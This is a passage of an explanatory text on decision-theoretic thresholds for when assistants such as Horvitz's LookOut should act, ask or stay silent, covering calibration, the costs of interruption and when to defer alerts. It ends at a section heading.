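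The threshold p* depends only on the two differences in utility, which makes the utilities easier to estimate. A designer doesn't need to know how happy an appointment makes someone, only how much better off they are than if they had made it themselves. Multiplying all four utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change p*.

The threshold changes with the user's circumstances. Horvitz gives the example of a large screen, where an unwanted window does less harm because it covers less of what the user is reading. If a larger screen raised u(A,¬G) from 0 to 0.5, the harm would fall to 0.4 and p* to 0.40. Being in a hurry can also lower the threshold. If making the appointment by hand were such a burden that u(¬A,G) fell to 0.1, the benefit of acting would rise to 0.9 and p* would be 0.50 on the original screen. LookOut should then open the form for a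 message that it would have left alone if the user were not in a hurry, even though the classifier's estimate is the same.

### Adding the question

Asking adds two more outcomes. D, for dialog, means that LookOut asks the user whether they want an appointment. If they do, they say yes, LookOut opens the form, and the result is almost as good as if it had acted at once, so u(D,G) might be 0.85. If they don't, they have to read the question and dismiss it. This is worse than hearing nothing but much better than having to close an unwanted form, so u(D,¬G) might be 0.7. The expected utility of asking is

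eu(D) = p × u(D,G) + (1 − p) × u(D,¬G).

This is a third straight line, flatter than the other two, because asking is never the best or worst response when the user's goal is known. With these values, the three options compare as follows.

| Probability that the user wants an appointment | Do nothing | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | **0.80** | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | **0.775** | 0.50 |
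| 0.6 | 0.60 | **0.79** | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.835 | **0.90** |

There are now two thresholds. Each comes from the same derivation as before, applied to a different pair of options. Between doing nothing and asking, the harm of an unneeded question is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, and the benefit of a needed one is 0.85 − 0.4 = 0.45:

p*(¬A,D) = [u(¬A,¬G) − u(D,¬G)] / {[u(¬A,¬G) − u(D,¬G)] + [u(D,G) − u(¬A,G)]} = 0.2 / 0.65 ≈ 0.31.

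Between asking and acting, the harm of going ahead wrongly is 0.7 − 0 = 0.7, and the benefit of skipping a needless question is 1 − 0.85 = 0.15:

p*(D,A) = [u(D,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] / {[u(D,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] + [u(A,G) − u(D,G)]} = 0.7 / 0.85 ≈ 0.82.

LookOut should do nothing if the probability that the user wants the action is below about 31%, ask if it is between 31% and 82%, and act if it is above 82%. The old 60% threshold between doing nothing and acting no longer affects the choice, because asking is better than both at that point. Asking has its largest advantage at 60%, since doing nothing and acting are equally good there.

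Doctors had used the same structure for years. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, derives two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without further tests above the upper one, and test only in between. LookOut's question takes the place of the medical test, with the advantage that the user usually knows what they want.

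Even so, a user may misread the question or not answer it, so u(D,G) and u(D,¬G) have to average over everything that can follow the question. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) models these possibilities for a robot that has failed at a task and can either attempt a repair or first ask a person what went wrong. An answer can lead to the right repair, leave the robot with only its own diagnosis, or lead to the wrong repair. In the paper's example, a wrong repair lowers utility by 10 units. If asking lowers utility by 1 unit, the robot should ask whenever the probability that its own diagnosis is right is below 0.82. That threshold falls to 0.59 if asking lowers utility by 3 units, and to 0.24 at 6 units. At 10 units, asking lowers utility as much as the mistake it might prevent, so the robot should never ask.

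### Costly mistakes and busy users

Suppose that LookOut also sent a reply accepting the meeting, and that a wrong reply could offend a client. Let u(A,¬G) be −3 instead of 0. The upper threshold is then

p*(D,A) = (0.7 + 3) / (0.7 + 3 + 0.15) = 3.7 / 3.85 ≈ 0.96.

The lower threshold stays at 0.31, because it compares asking with doing nothing and neither involves a wrong reply. LookOut should therefore not become more reluctant to approach the user. It should ask in many of the cases where it would have acted, including some where it is 95% sure of the answer. Without the option of asking, the threshold for acting would be about 0.87, and below that the user would get no help at all. (A utility of −3 is outside Horvitz's scale from zero to one, but adding 3 to all six utilities and dividing by 4 brings them back onto it without changing any threshold.)

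In *CATWAY*, Derner (2026) derives thresholds of this kind for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. His example assigns an unsafe instruction a loss of 20 for carrying it out, 2 for asking about it and 0 for refusing it. For a clear and harmless instruction, the losses are 0, 1 and 4. If every instruction is one of these two kinds, the robot should carry it out only when the probability that it is harmless is above 18/19, or about 95%. It should refuse when the probability is below 40%, and ask when it is in between.

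Suppose instead that the LookOut user is busy, so that a question is worth only 0.7 when they want an appointment and 0.4 when they don't. Asking would beat doing nothing only if the probability that they want one is above about 0.63, and would beat acting only if it is below about 0.57. No probability meets both conditions, so asking is never best. LookOut should use the single threshold of 0.60 again, acting above it and doing nothing below it.

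It is quicker to check only the probability where acting and doing nothing are worth the same. Asking has its best chance there, because one of the other two options is better when the software is certain of the user's goal. At a probability of 0.60, acting and doing nothing are both worth 0.60, while asking is worth 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.58. Asking falls short by only 0.02, but this is enough to show that it is never the best option.

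Software should still sometimes ask busy people questions. This example lowers the utility of a question but leaves the utility of a wrong action at 0, although a busy user would probably also resent an unwanted form more. If the utility of a wrong action fell to −0.5, asking would again be best at probabilities between about 0.63 and 0.75. Being busy lowers the utility of both questions and wrong actions, and whether the software should ask depends on which falls more.

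The rule also treats each message separately. If LookOut asks about ten messages in a morning, the tenth question is assigned the same utility as the first unless somebody adjusts it. Ignoring the earlier questions could be a serious omission when mistakes do a lot of harm, because LookOut then asks over the widest range of probabilities.

### Where the utilities come from

LookOut came with default utilities, which users could replace with their own. The program then calculated new thresholds from the user's values. Horvitz does not give the default values or explain how his team chose them.

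Few people could say offhand whether an unneeded question is worth 0.7 or 0.6 to them, so LookOut also let users set the two thresholds directly. This is easier to understand, because users only have to decide how sure the program should be before it asks and before it acts. Horvitz and Jacobs give 0.4 and 0.7 as example thresholds, with which LookOut would ask about a message with a probability of 0.6. They imagine a wary user who wants LookOut to act without asking only above 90%, and a more trusting user who is tired of confirming its suggestions and lowers the threshold to 70%.

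Horvitz notes that setting a threshold directly still implies a judgment about utilities. A user who picks 90% is treating the harm of acting wrongly instead of asking as nine times the benefit of skipping a needless question. At 70%, the ratio is only seven to three. Users may not realize they are making this trade-off. A fixed threshold also doesn't adjust when the user is in a hurry or moves to a larger screen, but a program that calculates its thresholds from utilities can.

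The designer can also choose the numbers openly, as a matter of policy. Derner says that his costs are a preference rather than an estimate, and he repeated his analysis with ten other sets of costs. Choosing the numbers this way is reasonable when an operator is responsible for a robot and the worst outcome is an injury. It is less satisfactory for an email program, which is meant to make life easier for a particular person with their own preferences.

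Designers can also guess wrong about which mistakes people mind. In *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) tested a program much like LookOut that highlighted meeting requests in email and let people add them to a calendar with a click. They made two versions, each of which classified 10 of the 20 messages correctly. One highlighted eight messages that were not meeting requests and missed two that were. The other wrongly highlighted two and missed eight. The researchers expected people to prefer the version with fewer false alarms, which practitioners generally believed was better for users.

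They found the opposite. Among the 325 participants whose answers they kept, those with the version that made more false alarms rated its accuracy about 13 percentage points higher and were more willing to accept it, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. The researchers suggest that false alarms were easier to recover from, because users could ignore a wrong highlight but had to type in the date and time themselves after a miss.

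In Horvitz's terms, u(A,¬G) was high because the program only colored a sentence instead of opening a window over it. The result may not apply to LookOut, whose actions were more intrusive. Participants were also paid to deal with every message, so they could not ignore a meeting the program missed, as they might at work. Still, the experiment is good evidence that the utilities depend on the details of the interface, and that designers should measure them instead of relying on what practitioners generally believe.

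### When the probabilities are wrong

The thresholds work well only if the software's probabilities are reasonably well calibrated. LookOut's may not have been, because half the messages in its initial training set were relevant to the calendar, probably a much higher share than in most people's mail.

Suppose a certain combination of words appears in 45 of the 500 relevant messages and 5 of the 500 irrelevant ones. A classifier that fits this set perfectly gives a message with that combination a 90% probability of being relevant (45 out of 50). Now suppose that only 100 of every 1,000 messages in the user's actual inbox are relevant. At the same rates, the combination appears in 9 of those 100 and in 9 of the other 900, so the true probability is 50%. With the utilities above, LookOut acts because 90% is over the upper threshold. Acting gives the user an average utility of 0.5, which is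 worse than asking (0.775) or doing nothing (0.65).

Designers can correct for this if they know how common relevant messages are, and learning from the user's own mail should also help over time. Horvitz does not say whether his team made such a correction or how well calibrated LookOut's probabilities were.

A designer can check whether a threshold is useful without testing every probability. *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows how to do this for medical predictions, and the same reasoning applies to LookOut when it can only act or do nothing. Acting above the threshold is better than never acting if the user wanted the action in more than p* of the cases where the software acted. It is better than always acting if the user would have wanted the action in less than p* of the cases where the software did nothing. With p* at 0.60, a designer would collect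 the messages for which LookOut opened a form and count how many of those forms users wanted. If users wanted 50% of them, the average message in that group brings a benefit of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and a harm of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so users would be better off with the automatic service turned off.

Software acts or asks too often when its probabilities are too high, and misses chances to help when they are too low. How much an error matters depends on where it falls. If LookOut estimates 95% when the true probability is 85%, the error does no harm because acting is still the right choice. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* notes that poor calibration matters especially for probabilities close to the threshold, where a small error can change the decision. Each such change does little harm, though, because the two options have nearly the same expected utility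 near the threshold. If LookOut estimates 85% when the true probability is 80%, it acts, and the expected utility is only 0.02 lower than if it had asked.

Large errors in the estimated probability lose more utility, and the loss is much greater when mistakes do serious harm. Suppose the version of LookOut that replies to clients estimates 97% when the true probability is 80%. Acting has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−3) = 0.2, while asking has 0.82. A high threshold protects the user only if the software can distinguish 97% from 80%. This is hard to check, because cases with such high probabilities may be rare and mistakes among them should be rarer still.

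Following the correct threshold reduces the losses caused by overconfidence but doesn't eliminate them. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models that could either answer a question or decline. A right answer scored 1, a wrong one lost a stated penalty, and declining scored 0. With a penalty of 10, the threshold for answering is 10/11, or about 91%. On a set of very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, applying the correct threshold to each model's stated confidence would have given every model a better score than its own choices did. All ten would still have scored below zero, which is worse than declining every question. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reported an average confidence of 85%, and its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 73 percentage points on average.

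When estimates are poor enough, a crude threshold can work better than a derived one. In *PRISM*, Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested several rules for offering unrequested help on recorded activity from coding, writing and daily life, with a panel of language models judging when help was wanted. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the software offered help at 92% of the moments that called for it, and 72% of its offers were right. With a threshold derived by weighing the harm of false alarms against that of missed chances, it offered help at only 39% of those moments, and 60% of its offers were right.

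Fu and colleagues attribute the fixed threshold's advantage to uncalibrated probabilities, but that may be only part of the explanation. A stricter threshold should miss more opportunities but be right more often when it makes an offer. The cost-based threshold missed more opportunities and was also right less often. If both rules used the same estimates, the moments with the highest estimates were not the ones where people most wanted help. Recalibration that only stretches or shrinks the estimates cannot fix this, because it leaves them in the same order.

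Good calibration is not enough either. If one message in ten leads to an appointment, a program could give every message a probability of 10%. Its probabilities would be perfectly calibrated, but it would never act. Derner found a less extreme version of this problem when he estimated a robot's confidence by asking a language model the same question ten times and counting the votes. The votes were often unanimous, so very different instructions got the same probability. In two of the six setups he tested, that probability was too low for the robot to carry out any clear instruction. Adding graded scores for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk fixed this, because they separated the safer instructions from the others. On one outside set of tests, the scores reduced the average cost per instruction from 0.49 to 0.13 in one of those setups and to 0.09 in the other.

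Horvitz's 1999 paper reports no controlled test of whether LookOut helped its users. It also does not report how often users accepted the program's offers or closed a form they did not want. Those counts would have shown whether LookOut's thresholds were roughly right.

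## What an interruption costs and when to make it

The thresholds for acting and asking depend on how much an interruption harms the user. In the LookOut example, opening the appointment form was worth 1 if the user wanted it and 0 if they didn't, and the threshold for opening it was 60%. Suppose the user is concentrating on something else, and opening the form is worth 0.3 less in both cases, since even a wanted form interrupts. The harm of an unwanted form rises from 0.9 to 1.2, the benefit of a wanted one falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and the threshold becomes 1.2 / 1.5, or 80%. If the interruption lowers both values by 0.6 instead, the threshold reaches 100%, and LookOut should never open the form unasked.

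The cost of interruption is the lost time, lost attention, errors and annoyance that software causes when it interrupts a user's work. A designer who wants a single number has to combine these effects, and experiments show that they don't always rise and fall together.

### Interruptions in the laboratory

The clearest evidence that timing matters comes from *On the need for attention-aware systems* (Bailey and Konstan, 2006). In this study, 50 students and working professionals did 18 computer tasks, such as adding four numbers, counting the times a word appeared in a table, or answering questions about a passage. Most tasks took around half a minute. Twelve times, a window covered the work and the participant had to either choose a headline for a news summary or decide whether to trade a stock. The window appeared about midway through a task for half of the participants and between tasks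 for the other half. The two groups otherwise did the same work.

| Average result | Window between tasks | Window during tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per main task | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Annoyance at the window, from 1 to 25 | 7.3 | 11.4 |
| Rise in anxiety over the session, on a scale from 20 to 80 | 6.3 | 11.7 |

People in the second group also worked more slowly on interrupted tasks than on uninterrupted ones, even excluding the time they spent on the window. The slowdown ranged from 3% for filling in a registration form to 27% for counting words, and tended to be larger for harder tasks. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how long they spent on the main tasks overall, which Bailey and Konstan attribute to large differences in speed between people. The evidence for waiting until a task is finished is therefore stronger for errors and annoyance than for time.

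People in the group interrupted during tasks made no more errors on the interrupted tasks than on the others, but they made about twice as many on both as the other group did. Bailey and Konstan suggest that people who expected an interruption kept some attention in reserve for it. They thought of this explanation after seeing the results and did not test it. If it is right, expecting alerts causes errors even in tasks that no alert interrupts, and a program that estimates the harm from each alert separately will miss those errors.

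Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, found the opposite effect on speed. Their participants finished interrupted tasks faster than uninterrupted ones, with no difference in quality, but reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort. The researchers concluded that people make up for interruptions by working faster. Software that measured only time and errors would therefore count these interruptions as beneficial. The effect on speed probably depends on the task and on how much slack people have, but people felt worse in both experiments, after badly timed interruptions in the first and after interruptions in general in the second.

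### Interruptions at work

In the laboratory, people had to deal with the window at once and then return to their task, but nobody enforces this in an office. Mark, Gonzalez and Harris (2005), in *No Task Left Behind?*, observed 24 information workers and found that interruptions broke into 57% of their activities. An often quoted figure from observations of this sort is that people take about 23 minutes to get back to interrupted work. That time includes work on about two other projects on average, so it doesn't measure how long people need to remember where they were.

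Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, studied how 27 Microsoft employees responded to email and instant-message alerts. For two weeks, a background program on their computers recorded which windows they used and when alerts arrived. The participants received about four email alerts and three message alerts an hour. They switched to the email program within 15 seconds of 41% of email alerts, and to the messaging program within 15 seconds of 71% of message alerts.

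After an email alert, people spent an average of nine and a half minutes away before returning to any of the work they had left, because once in the email program they read other messages and opened other applications. Those who had responded at once then took about another 16 and a half minutes to get back into what they had been doing. After 27% of alerts, more than two hours passed before people returned to the windows they had just been using.

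These averages overstate what a typical alert does, because a few very long absences pull them up. For the 16-and-a-half-minute average, the standard deviation was over 27 minutes. Iqbal and Horvitz also had to guess which switches an alert had caused, so they counted any switch within 15 seconds of one. The people they interviewed all said they habitually checked their email with or without alerts, so the averages include some detours that would have happened anyway.

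It also shows that people limit the disruption themselves. When they took more than 15 seconds to respond to an email alert, they responded after seven and a half minutes on average. In the meantime they finished paragraphs at a higher rate than usual, apparently to leave the work in a state they could return to. People also returned sooner to windows that stayed more than 75% visible than to windows that were mostly covered. LookOut and similar programs therefore have a reason to use small windows, since a window that covers the user's work is annoying and also hides the reminder to go back to it.

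Resuming a task after an interruption takes more than returning to the right window. In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber examined 10,000 recorded sessions of 85 programmers. The programmer began writing code within a minute in only 10% of the sessions. Some of that delay is ordinary preparation, such as reading code or checking what a colleague has changed, but it suggests that programmers may have to reconstruct a lot of context before they can continue. Unrequested coding suggestions can cause the same difficulty if they appear at the wrong time.

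### Averaging over states of attention

A program deciding whether to interrupt does not know how deeply the user is concentrating, so it has to average over the possibilities. Horvitz and Apacible (2003), in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, write the expected cost of interruption as

ECI = Σ p(Aⱼ | E) × u(Dᵢ, Aⱼ).

Here Aⱼ is one of the user's possible states of attention, such as focused work alone, a conversation in the office or driving. E is the evidence from the computer and its sensors. The term u(Dᵢ, Aⱼ) is the cost of disruption Dᵢ, such as a phone call or a silent pop-up, when the user is in state Aⱼ. As with expected utility, the sum weights each cost by the probability that the user is in that state.

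Suppose a program estimates a 0.6 probability that the user is writing with full concentration, 0.3 that they are browsing, and 0.1 that they are free. A pop-up alert would cost them $1.50 in the first case, $0.40 in the second, and nothing in the third. Its expected cost is 0.6 × 1.50 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0 = $1.02.

The dollar figures are what users say they would pay to avoid the disruption. They put the cost of an interruption in the same unit as the value of the information, so a program can subtract one from the other. Horvitz and Apacible report that users were comfortable giving such figures. The figures may still be inaccurate, because nobody actually had to pay them and people are often poor judges of hypothetical prices. Asking for a separate price for each kind of disruption is still useful. In one example from Horvitz and Apacible, a phone call had the highest expected cost,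 and a small silent picture in a corner of the screen had the lowest. If a program can choose among several forms of alert, a message may be worth the small picture but not the phone call.

### How well software can recognize a bad moment

Horvitz's group built its first attention models by hand, as it had for Lumière, and trained later ones on examples. Horvitz and Apacible filmed people over the shoulder as they worked in their offices, in five one-hour sessions per person, while software recorded their computer use, calendar, nearby conversation and direction of gaze. The participants then watched the film and marked when the cost of interrupting them was low, medium or high. The software divided the recording into two-second slices, built a Bayesian network from 85% of them and tested it on the rest.

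| Correct classifications | First participant | Second participant |
|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the most common level | 53% | 37% |
| Activity on the computer only | 64% | 60% |
| All evidence | 73% | 64% |
| All evidence, but with the other participant's model | 32% | 28% |

The personal models were clearly more accurate than always guessing the most common level, and most of the improvement came from evidence that any computer could collect without a camera or microphone. But the researchers made the test easier by choosing the test slices at random. The first participant's level changed only 202 times in 9,384 slices, or about once every minute and a half, so almost every test slice came from the same period as training slices only seconds away. Testing on a new day would have been fairer, and the accuracy would probably have been lower.

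The last row of the table shows the risk of shipping such a model ready-made. With a model trained on the other person, the software did worse than it would have by ignoring the evidence. A model trained on these two participants and a third classified 55% of the first participant's slices correctly and 66% of the second's. That is far better than using the other person's model, but for the first participant it is barely better than the simple guess, and the model was still tested on people whose data it was trained on.

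*BusyBody* (Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, 2004) replaced the film with a small window that popped up from time to time and asked whether the user was busy. After several weeks, the models for four Microsoft employees were right 70%, 71%, 85% and 87% of the time. The paper gives no baseline, and a program that always answers "busy" would be right 85% of the time for a person who is busy 85% of the time. The two best results came from the participants who had answered most often, with 2,365 and 1,449 examples against 789 and 470 for the others. This method has to interrupt people to collect its training data, and participants found the questions somewhat annoying.

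A team at Carnegie Mellon University that included Scott Hudson and James Fogarty had asked which sensors would be worth building. As Horvitz and Apacible describe the study, the team interrupted several office workers at intervals to ask how interruptible they were. Researchers stood in for the sensors and noted whether people were talking, writing or handling the phone, who else was present, and whether the door was open. In statistical models built from these notes, the most useful signs were talking, people's positions in the room and keyboard use. Such a study can show that a perfect talking detector would help before anyone builds one, but real sensors will also register a radio as a conversation. In later work, Fogarty and colleagues used software and sensors instead of observers to collect information on conversations, office doors and computer use.

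### Setting the cost of delay against the cost of interrupting

A program that minimized only the cost of interruption would never interrupt anyone, so it must also estimate what the user loses by hearing the news later. In *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999) estimate this loss for email by assigning each message a probability of belonging to each of several urgency classes. Each class has a rate at which the user loses value while the message goes unread. The average of these rates, weighted by the class probabilities, is the message's expected criticality, which is the expected loss for each minute of delay.

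Most people look at their inbox now and then without any prompting. An alert is therefore only worth the time it saves compared with the moment when the user would have looked anyway. With a constant rate of loss, the net value of an alert comes down to

net value = (expected loss per minute) × (expected minutes until the user would look anyway) − (expected cost of interruption).

Suppose an urgent message loses 20 cents of value a minute and an ordinary one loses 1 cent. A new message has a 20% chance of being urgent, so its expected loss is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 1 = 4.8 cents a minute. The user, who is probably writing, will look at the inbox in about 15 minutes. Alerting them now would save 15 × 4.8 = 72 cents, but interrupting them has an expected cost of $1.02, as calculated above. The program should stay silent, because the alert would leave the user 30 cents worse off on average.

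Changing either of two estimates reverses this result. If the user won't check messages for another 30 minutes, the alert saves $1.44 and has a net value of 42 cents. If the message's wording raises the probability that it is urgent to 50%, the expected loss is 10.5 cents a minute, and the alert saves about $1.58 over 15 minutes.

Several messages together can also justify an interruption that none of them justifies alone. Three messages like the first would be worth 3 × 72 cents, or $2.16, and a single alert that summarizes all three might cost $1.30 because it takes longer to read. The combined alert would have a net value of 86 cents. Horvitz and colleagues point out that adding up the values can overestimate the benefit, since messages that arrive in a row often concern the same thing. For example, the last of three replies in one conversation may contain nearly all the news.

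The estimates of urgency came from a text classifier like LookOut's. It learned from about 1,500 messages, using features such as whether the sender wrote to the user alone, whether the message contained a phrase like "as soon as possible", and whether it referred to a future date. In one test, a member of the research team rated the urgency of 200 messages that had arrived over three days, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.9 with the program's estimates. The agreement is impressive, but the test covered only one person's mail, and that person had helped design the program.

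The team built these methods into a family of prototypes called Priorities. An early version, which Microsoft employees tested widely, sorted their email by urgency and could play different sounds or forward messages to a pager. Only a more advanced version decided whether to alert the user by calculating the alert's net value. Horvitz and colleagues thought the approach could fundamentally change how people work with email, but they reported no comparison between people whose alerts followed the calculation and people who got every alert or none.

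### Waiting for the user to become free

The test for a positive net value compares an alert now with no alert at all, so it can recommend an interruption that would be much better a minute later. Suppose the user is certainly doing focused writing, so that interrupting costs the full $1.50, and the message is the one that loses 10.5 cents a minute. If the user won't look for 15 minutes, alerting them now is about 8 cents better than silence. But if they usually become free within a minute or so, waiting until then would cost about 10 cents in delay and nothing for the interruption.

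Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, studied a policy that takes advantage of this. The software holds a message while the user is busy and delivers it as soon as they become free. If they are still busy when a time limit runs out, it interrupts them. Let c be the cost of interrupting a busy user, f(t) the loss from delaying the message until time t, and g(t) the probability that the user is still busy then. With a limit of t, the expected total cost is

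W(t) = [c + f(t)] × g(t) + ∫₀ᵗ −g′(s) f(s) ds.

The first part covers the case where the user stays busy throughout and suffers both the interruption and the whole delay. The integral covers the cases where the user becomes free at an earlier time s and suffers only the delay until then.

The best limit has a simple interpretation if a busy user is equally likely to become free in any given second, however long they have already been busy. Call this rate λ. Waiting a moment longer loses f′(t), the rate at which the message is losing value, and it brings a chance λ of saving the whole cost c. The software should keep waiting while

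f′(t) < λ × c.

If users become free after one minute on average and interrupting them costs $1.50, the software should wait unless the message loses more than $1.50 in value per minute, which few emails do. If a message loses value at a slow, constant rate, the software should wait until the user is free, however long that takes.

A time limit is useful when the loss suddenly speeds up. For example, a user might receive a message about a meeting that starts in four minutes, two minutes' walk away. For the first two minutes, delaying the message costs the user about 5 cents a minute in lost preparation time. After that the user will be late, and each further minute costs $3. The best limit is two minutes, when the rate of loss crosses $1.50 a minute. There is about a 14% chance that the user will still be busy then and the software will have to interrupt. The expected cost with this limit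 is about 25 cents, compared with $1.50 for interrupting at once and about 45 cents for waiting without a limit.

Once the meeting is over, delay does little more harm. The total loss therefore follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. Achloptas and Horvitz focus on losses of this shape because the shape makes the calculation quick. The software finds the first moment when the loss starts rising too fast, then compares the expected harm of ending the wait at that moment with the expected harm of waiting as long as it takes.

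The benefit of delaying an interruption depends on how soon busy people become free. Achloptas and Horvitz analyzed records from 113 Microsoft employees who used an experimental telephone system. Each employee had set rules for when they counted as busy, based on which program they were using and whether the microphone detected conversation. Over three working days, the system recorded 4,803 busy periods, which lasted 43 seconds on average. Most ended within a minute or two.

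A message will usually wait a little longer than that suggests. Long busy periods take up more of the day than short ones, so a message is more likely to arrive during a long one. With the average and spread that Achloptas and Horvitz report, a message arriving at a random moment in a busy period would wait about 53 seconds. For the two people filmed in the earlier study, Achloptas and Horvitz gave average waits of 11 and 101 seconds, half the average length of each person's busy periods. That would be right only if all of a person's busy periods were equally long.

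More seriously, the busy periods may not end when the system records them as ending. Under these rules, a programmer who switches to a web browser for five seconds to look up a command may count as available, although they are still keeping the whole problem in mind. If many of the short busy periods ended like this, software that waited for them to end would interrupt people at bad moments while treating the interruptions as harmless.

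### Waiting for a break in the task

Software can also time an interruption for when the user finishes a step in the work. Bailey and Konstan chose the gaps between tasks because psychologists had argued that people briefly free up mental resources when they finish something. People were much less annoyed when interrupted in these gaps than halfway through a task. Since the tasks took about 30 seconds, waiting for the gap would have delayed a halfway interruption by only about 15 seconds.

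Even participants who received the extra work between tasks were more annoyed by it when the main tasks were hard, and one said that after a hard task they wanted a break before starting something else. Bailey and Konstan think the previous task was still on people's minds. An alert might therefore be better after a short pause than the instant a task ends.

Larger tasks contain many breaks, and some are probably better moments to interrupt than others. In *If Not Now, When?*, Adamczyk and Bailey modelled how people divide a task into steps, used the models to choose when to interrupt, and measured the effects on performance and emotional state. This method is harder to apply outside the laboratory, because in an experiment the researchers know what the task is and where its steps end. In Bailey and Konstan's study, participants even clicked a link marked "finished". Ordinary software has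 to rely on signs such as a sent message or a closed file, so it misses breaks that leave no trace, like when a writer decides what the next paragraph will argue.

LookOut was designed to detect one kind of break, the moment when the user finishes reading a message. Horvitz recorded how long several users spent on a message before clicking LookOut's icon. The delay grew with the length of the message along an S-shaped curve. It was short for short messages, rose steeply for medium ones and increased little more for long ones. The published plot shows one user's data, for messages of up to 2,500 characters (roughly 400 words) and delays of up to ten seconds.

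Nobody reads 400 words in ten seconds, so the curve presumably levels off because people skimmed longer messages for the date or stopped reading once they had found it. A program that assumed a constant reading speed would wait far too long before offering help with a long message. LookOut used a standard curve by default, and it could also fit one to the individual user or wait for a fixed time that the user chose.

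These data are about as good as a designer could get, because they came from normal use and required no extra work from the user. They still differ slightly from what LookOut needed, because a person who clicks the icon after six seconds has already decided to make an appointment, and LookOut also has to time its offers to people who have not thought about making one. Horvitz did not report whether people accepted more offers, or minded them less, when LookOut timed them by the curve.

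### Where the estimates fail

All of these methods infer people's mental states from their behavior, and demanding mental work often looks like doing nothing. A mathematician staring at the screen, a lawyer rereading a clause and an employee wondering what to have for lunch would all be recorded as facing the computer without typing or talking. Lumière treated a pause as a sign that the user might want help, and a model of attention might treat the same pause as a sign that the user is free, but both would be wrong about the lawyer. More sensors solve only part of the problem. In Horvitz and Apacible's tests, a model that used only the camera was no better than always guessing the most common level for the first participant, though it did help with the second.

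Users' own reports are the only available standard of accuracy, but they are flawed too. Participants in the film study had to judge afterwards how bad an interruption would have been. BusyBody asked users at the time, and recorded them as busy if they ignored the question while using the computer or talking. This is reasonable, but it also counts people who just didn't feel like answering. Iqbal and Horvitz found that people spent longer on alerts and the diversions that followed than they realized, so people may underestimate how much an interruption disrupts them.

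People also differ in how long they stay busy, which affects when to interrupt them. One participant in the film study, a program manager, stayed busy for 21 seconds at a time on average, while the other, a software developer, stayed busy for 202 seconds. Holding a message until they became free would hardly delay it for the manager but could delay it by several minutes for the developer. A single default setting would suit one of them badly, but a personal model needs hours of film or hundreds of answers before it can do better. The BusyBody paper proposed starting with a general model and shifting gradually to a personal one as the answers accumulated.

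### Many programs and one person

The calculations so far assume that one program decides about all interruptions, but in practice every application on a computer or phone sends its own. *A Survey of Attention Management Systems in Ubiquitous Computing Environments* (2018) reports that phone notifications can be useful, for example when they warn of a traffic jam ahead, but can also break up people's attention, increase errors and stress, and annoy some users so much that they remove the application.

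Even if developers honestly calculated the net value of each application's alerts, users could still get too many. Suppose ten applications each have an alert whose benefit slightly exceeds the harm of a single interruption. If they send these one by one over an hour, the user never gets a long stretch of work and, if Bailey and Konstan are right about the effect of expecting interruptions, also makes more mistakes between alerts. None of the ten calculations includes these effects. Developers may also overstate the value of their alerts, because they often gain from the user's attention and don't bear the loss of work.

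Horvitz and colleagues envisioned a central "attention manager". Applications would submit their messages to it, and it alone would decide when to show them. It could combine ten alerts into one summary, and it would need only one model of the user's attention. But it would still have to compare an urgent email with a low-battery warning and a family message. To do so, it would have to estimate their urgency itself or accept the applications' estimates unchecked.

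This problem is harder for personal agents that follow someone's work, messages and health. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) describes such an agent noticing three things almost at once: a critical warning from a system at work, a burst of family messages about a school event, and an alert that the user hasn't moved for hours. The agent should raise the warning immediately, hold the health alert until there is a pause, and summarize the family messages later. If the messages instead said that one of the children was injured and on the way to hospital, they should come first, and the agent could pass the warning to a colleague. Ferreira argues that the order depends on what the user cares about and has entrusted to the agent, and that the signals alone don't determine it.

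Ferreira's work is theoretical and reports no experiments, and the 1999 method can already express much of his example. Delaying the news about the child would do enormous harm, while the school event can wait for hours. But in 1999, software that matched a list of phrases such as "as soon as possible" could not detect this difference in urgency from an ordinary sentence about a hospital. Language models are much better at this, so they should improve estimates of urgency more than any other part of the calculation.

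Language models help less in estimating what an interruption costs, because the evidence is in the user's head and not in the message. Researchers can easily overlook this, as Fu and colleagues' tests of unrequested help show. The tests relied on a panel of language models as judges, and such a panel can agree on a moment to interrupt that the user would have hated.

The same methods apply to someone supervising several agents that occasionally stop to report a result or ask for a decision. An agent waiting for an answer loses working time at a fairly steady rate, so the cost of delaying its question is easier to estimate than the cost of delaying an email. If five agents each lose 10 cents a minute while they wait, and the supervisor is concentrating on work that would cost $1.50 to interrupt, it is usually better to hold their questions for the next break and present them together. The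 supervisor still has to make every decision, though, and may stop reading carefully when approving a long list at once, which is one form of approval fatigue.

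## When a question is worth asking

In the LookOut example, someone had to assign utilities to asking, 0.85 if the user wanted an appointment and 0.7 if they didn't. That is manageable for a program with a single yes-or-no question, but an agent that books trips could ask about the airport, the date, the budget or the seat, and no designer can assign utilities to every question in advance. Software can instead work out a question's value from the decision it would inform. The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning an answer before deciding, not counting the drawbacks of asking.

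### Two airports

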